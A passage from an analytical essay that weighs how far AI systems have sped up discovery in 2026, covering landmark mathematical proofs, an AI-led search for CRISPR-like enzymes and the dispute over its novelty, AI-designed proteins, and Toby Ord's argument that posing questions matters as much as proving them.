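Leech and colleagues judged at least three of the October results worthy of a Fields Medal. Adding those to Navier–Stokes and the three later results gives at least seven landmarks in the 87 days from 8 September to 4 December, or about one every 12 days. That is nearly 300 times VentureBeat's rough historical rate of one a decade. Reaching one an hour would require a further speedup of about 300 times. The period begins and ends with a landmark, which exaggerates the rate slightly, and these problems were also some of the most attractive targets in mathematics. Even if the true factor is several times smaller, landmark proofs are arriving much faster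 than before.

### Results from the laboratory

The biological results from the same months are much harder to assess. In September, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR. In October, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that nobody yet knew what the system does.

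CNN also reported a dispute over whether the finding was new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspected people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told the New York Times in September that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

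If Mestre is right, this is another case of multiple discovery, and the search added little to what people had already found. If Anthropic is right, Claude found something new in 21 hours, but biologists must still experiment with the enzymes to learn what it does, and a faster database search can't replace those experiments.

OpenAI tested its models' protein designs in a laboratory. On 24 November it reported, in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, while specialized models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. The proteins were meant to attach to particular target molecules, as many drugs do, and some designs for each of the five targets showed evidence of binding. About 11% of all the designs worked, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs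 bound to targets*.

A success rate of 11% can be very useful when tests are cheap. If each design has an independent 11% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 has a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. But binding is only an early requirement for a drug, and a design that binds would still need slow tests in animals and patients.

These two cases can't show whether biology as a whole has accelerated. That would require counting, by the same rule, how many useful enzymes or proteins biologists found per year before AI and how many they find now, and neither announcement gives the pre-AI count.

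### Posing questions and answering them

All the mathematical landmarks answered questions that people had already asked. Toby Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August, argues that proof is only one part of mathematics, that mathematicians must also decide which questions are worth asking, and that their most important work has been to open new fields.

Ord's argument rests partly on the number of possible mathematical statements. There are more statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond, but chose them blindly, would almost certainly not reach an interesting one before the stars burned out. Human mathematicians somehow find good questions without examining most of the bad ones.

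A good question can also contain most of the information in its answer. Whoever asked "Can a smooth flow blow up?" supplied nearly all of the theorem's statement, which needs only a yes or a no added, although finding the proof might still take 90 years.

New fields matter for the rate of discovery because they replenish the supply of questions. Ord thinks mathematicians prove most of a field's profound, approachable theorems within its first few decades. Probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces gave them entirely new things to study, and both could have appeared much earlier. Ord believes someone could have explained the basic ideas of curved space to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. He sees very little evidence that AI can create new fields, but he doesn't claim that it never will.

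Patel replied in November that one could also say AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without needing the ability to ask powerful questions. This is a good argument against the view that a machine must master all of mathematics before it can do important work. Ord's point still stands, because the Clay Mathematics Institute had written down the question in 2000, and the agents could use Fefferman's official description of it.

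The disagreement matters more for the future rate than for the past one. The backlog of open questions could support a high rate of solutions for some time. Cunningham and Rush quote the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that AI would solve almost all of the field's current questions by the end of 2026. This seems very unlikely, since the October model solved only about 6% of its problems in full. But if AI does exhaust the backlog, discoveries can continue only as fast as people or machines pose new questions worth answering. A machine that learned to do this well would probably raise the rate again, since people took so long to think of some ideas that Euclid could have understood.

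### Which results would enter a list of major inventions

A broad chronology like Bunch and Hellemans's would almost certainly include the Navier–Stokes proof and the Riemann hypothesis, because it covers discoveries as well as inventions. How it would list the 372 October results is harder to predict. A compiler could give separate entries to a few famous ones, such as the Unique Games Conjecture, or record the whole release as one event. The choice could change the count for 2026 by dozens of entries, as many as Huebner's curve gives for a whole year.

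None of these results would make a list of basic innovations today. Theorems are not products, and fixing a flaw in Firefox improves an existing product. The CRISPR-like enzymes have no known use, and the proteins are still laboratory samples. By this measure, the discoveries described here have not yet raised the rate of major inventions, even though landmark proofs have become hundreds of times more frequent.

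The AI systems themselves are the most likely candidates for new entries. A service that proves difficult theorems on request would be a radically new product, and a compiler could date it to when customers could first buy it. However many theorems it proved, it might get only one entry, or share one with chatbots and coding agents. But a compiler working in 2026 might instead split AI into a dozen products, much as Haustein and Neuwirth did with computing.

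Some of the discoveries may lead to basic innovations, though that could take decades, as it did with CRISPR. Even if one of November's protein designs were ready for human trials now, it would reach the market in about 2037, given typical trial and approval times.
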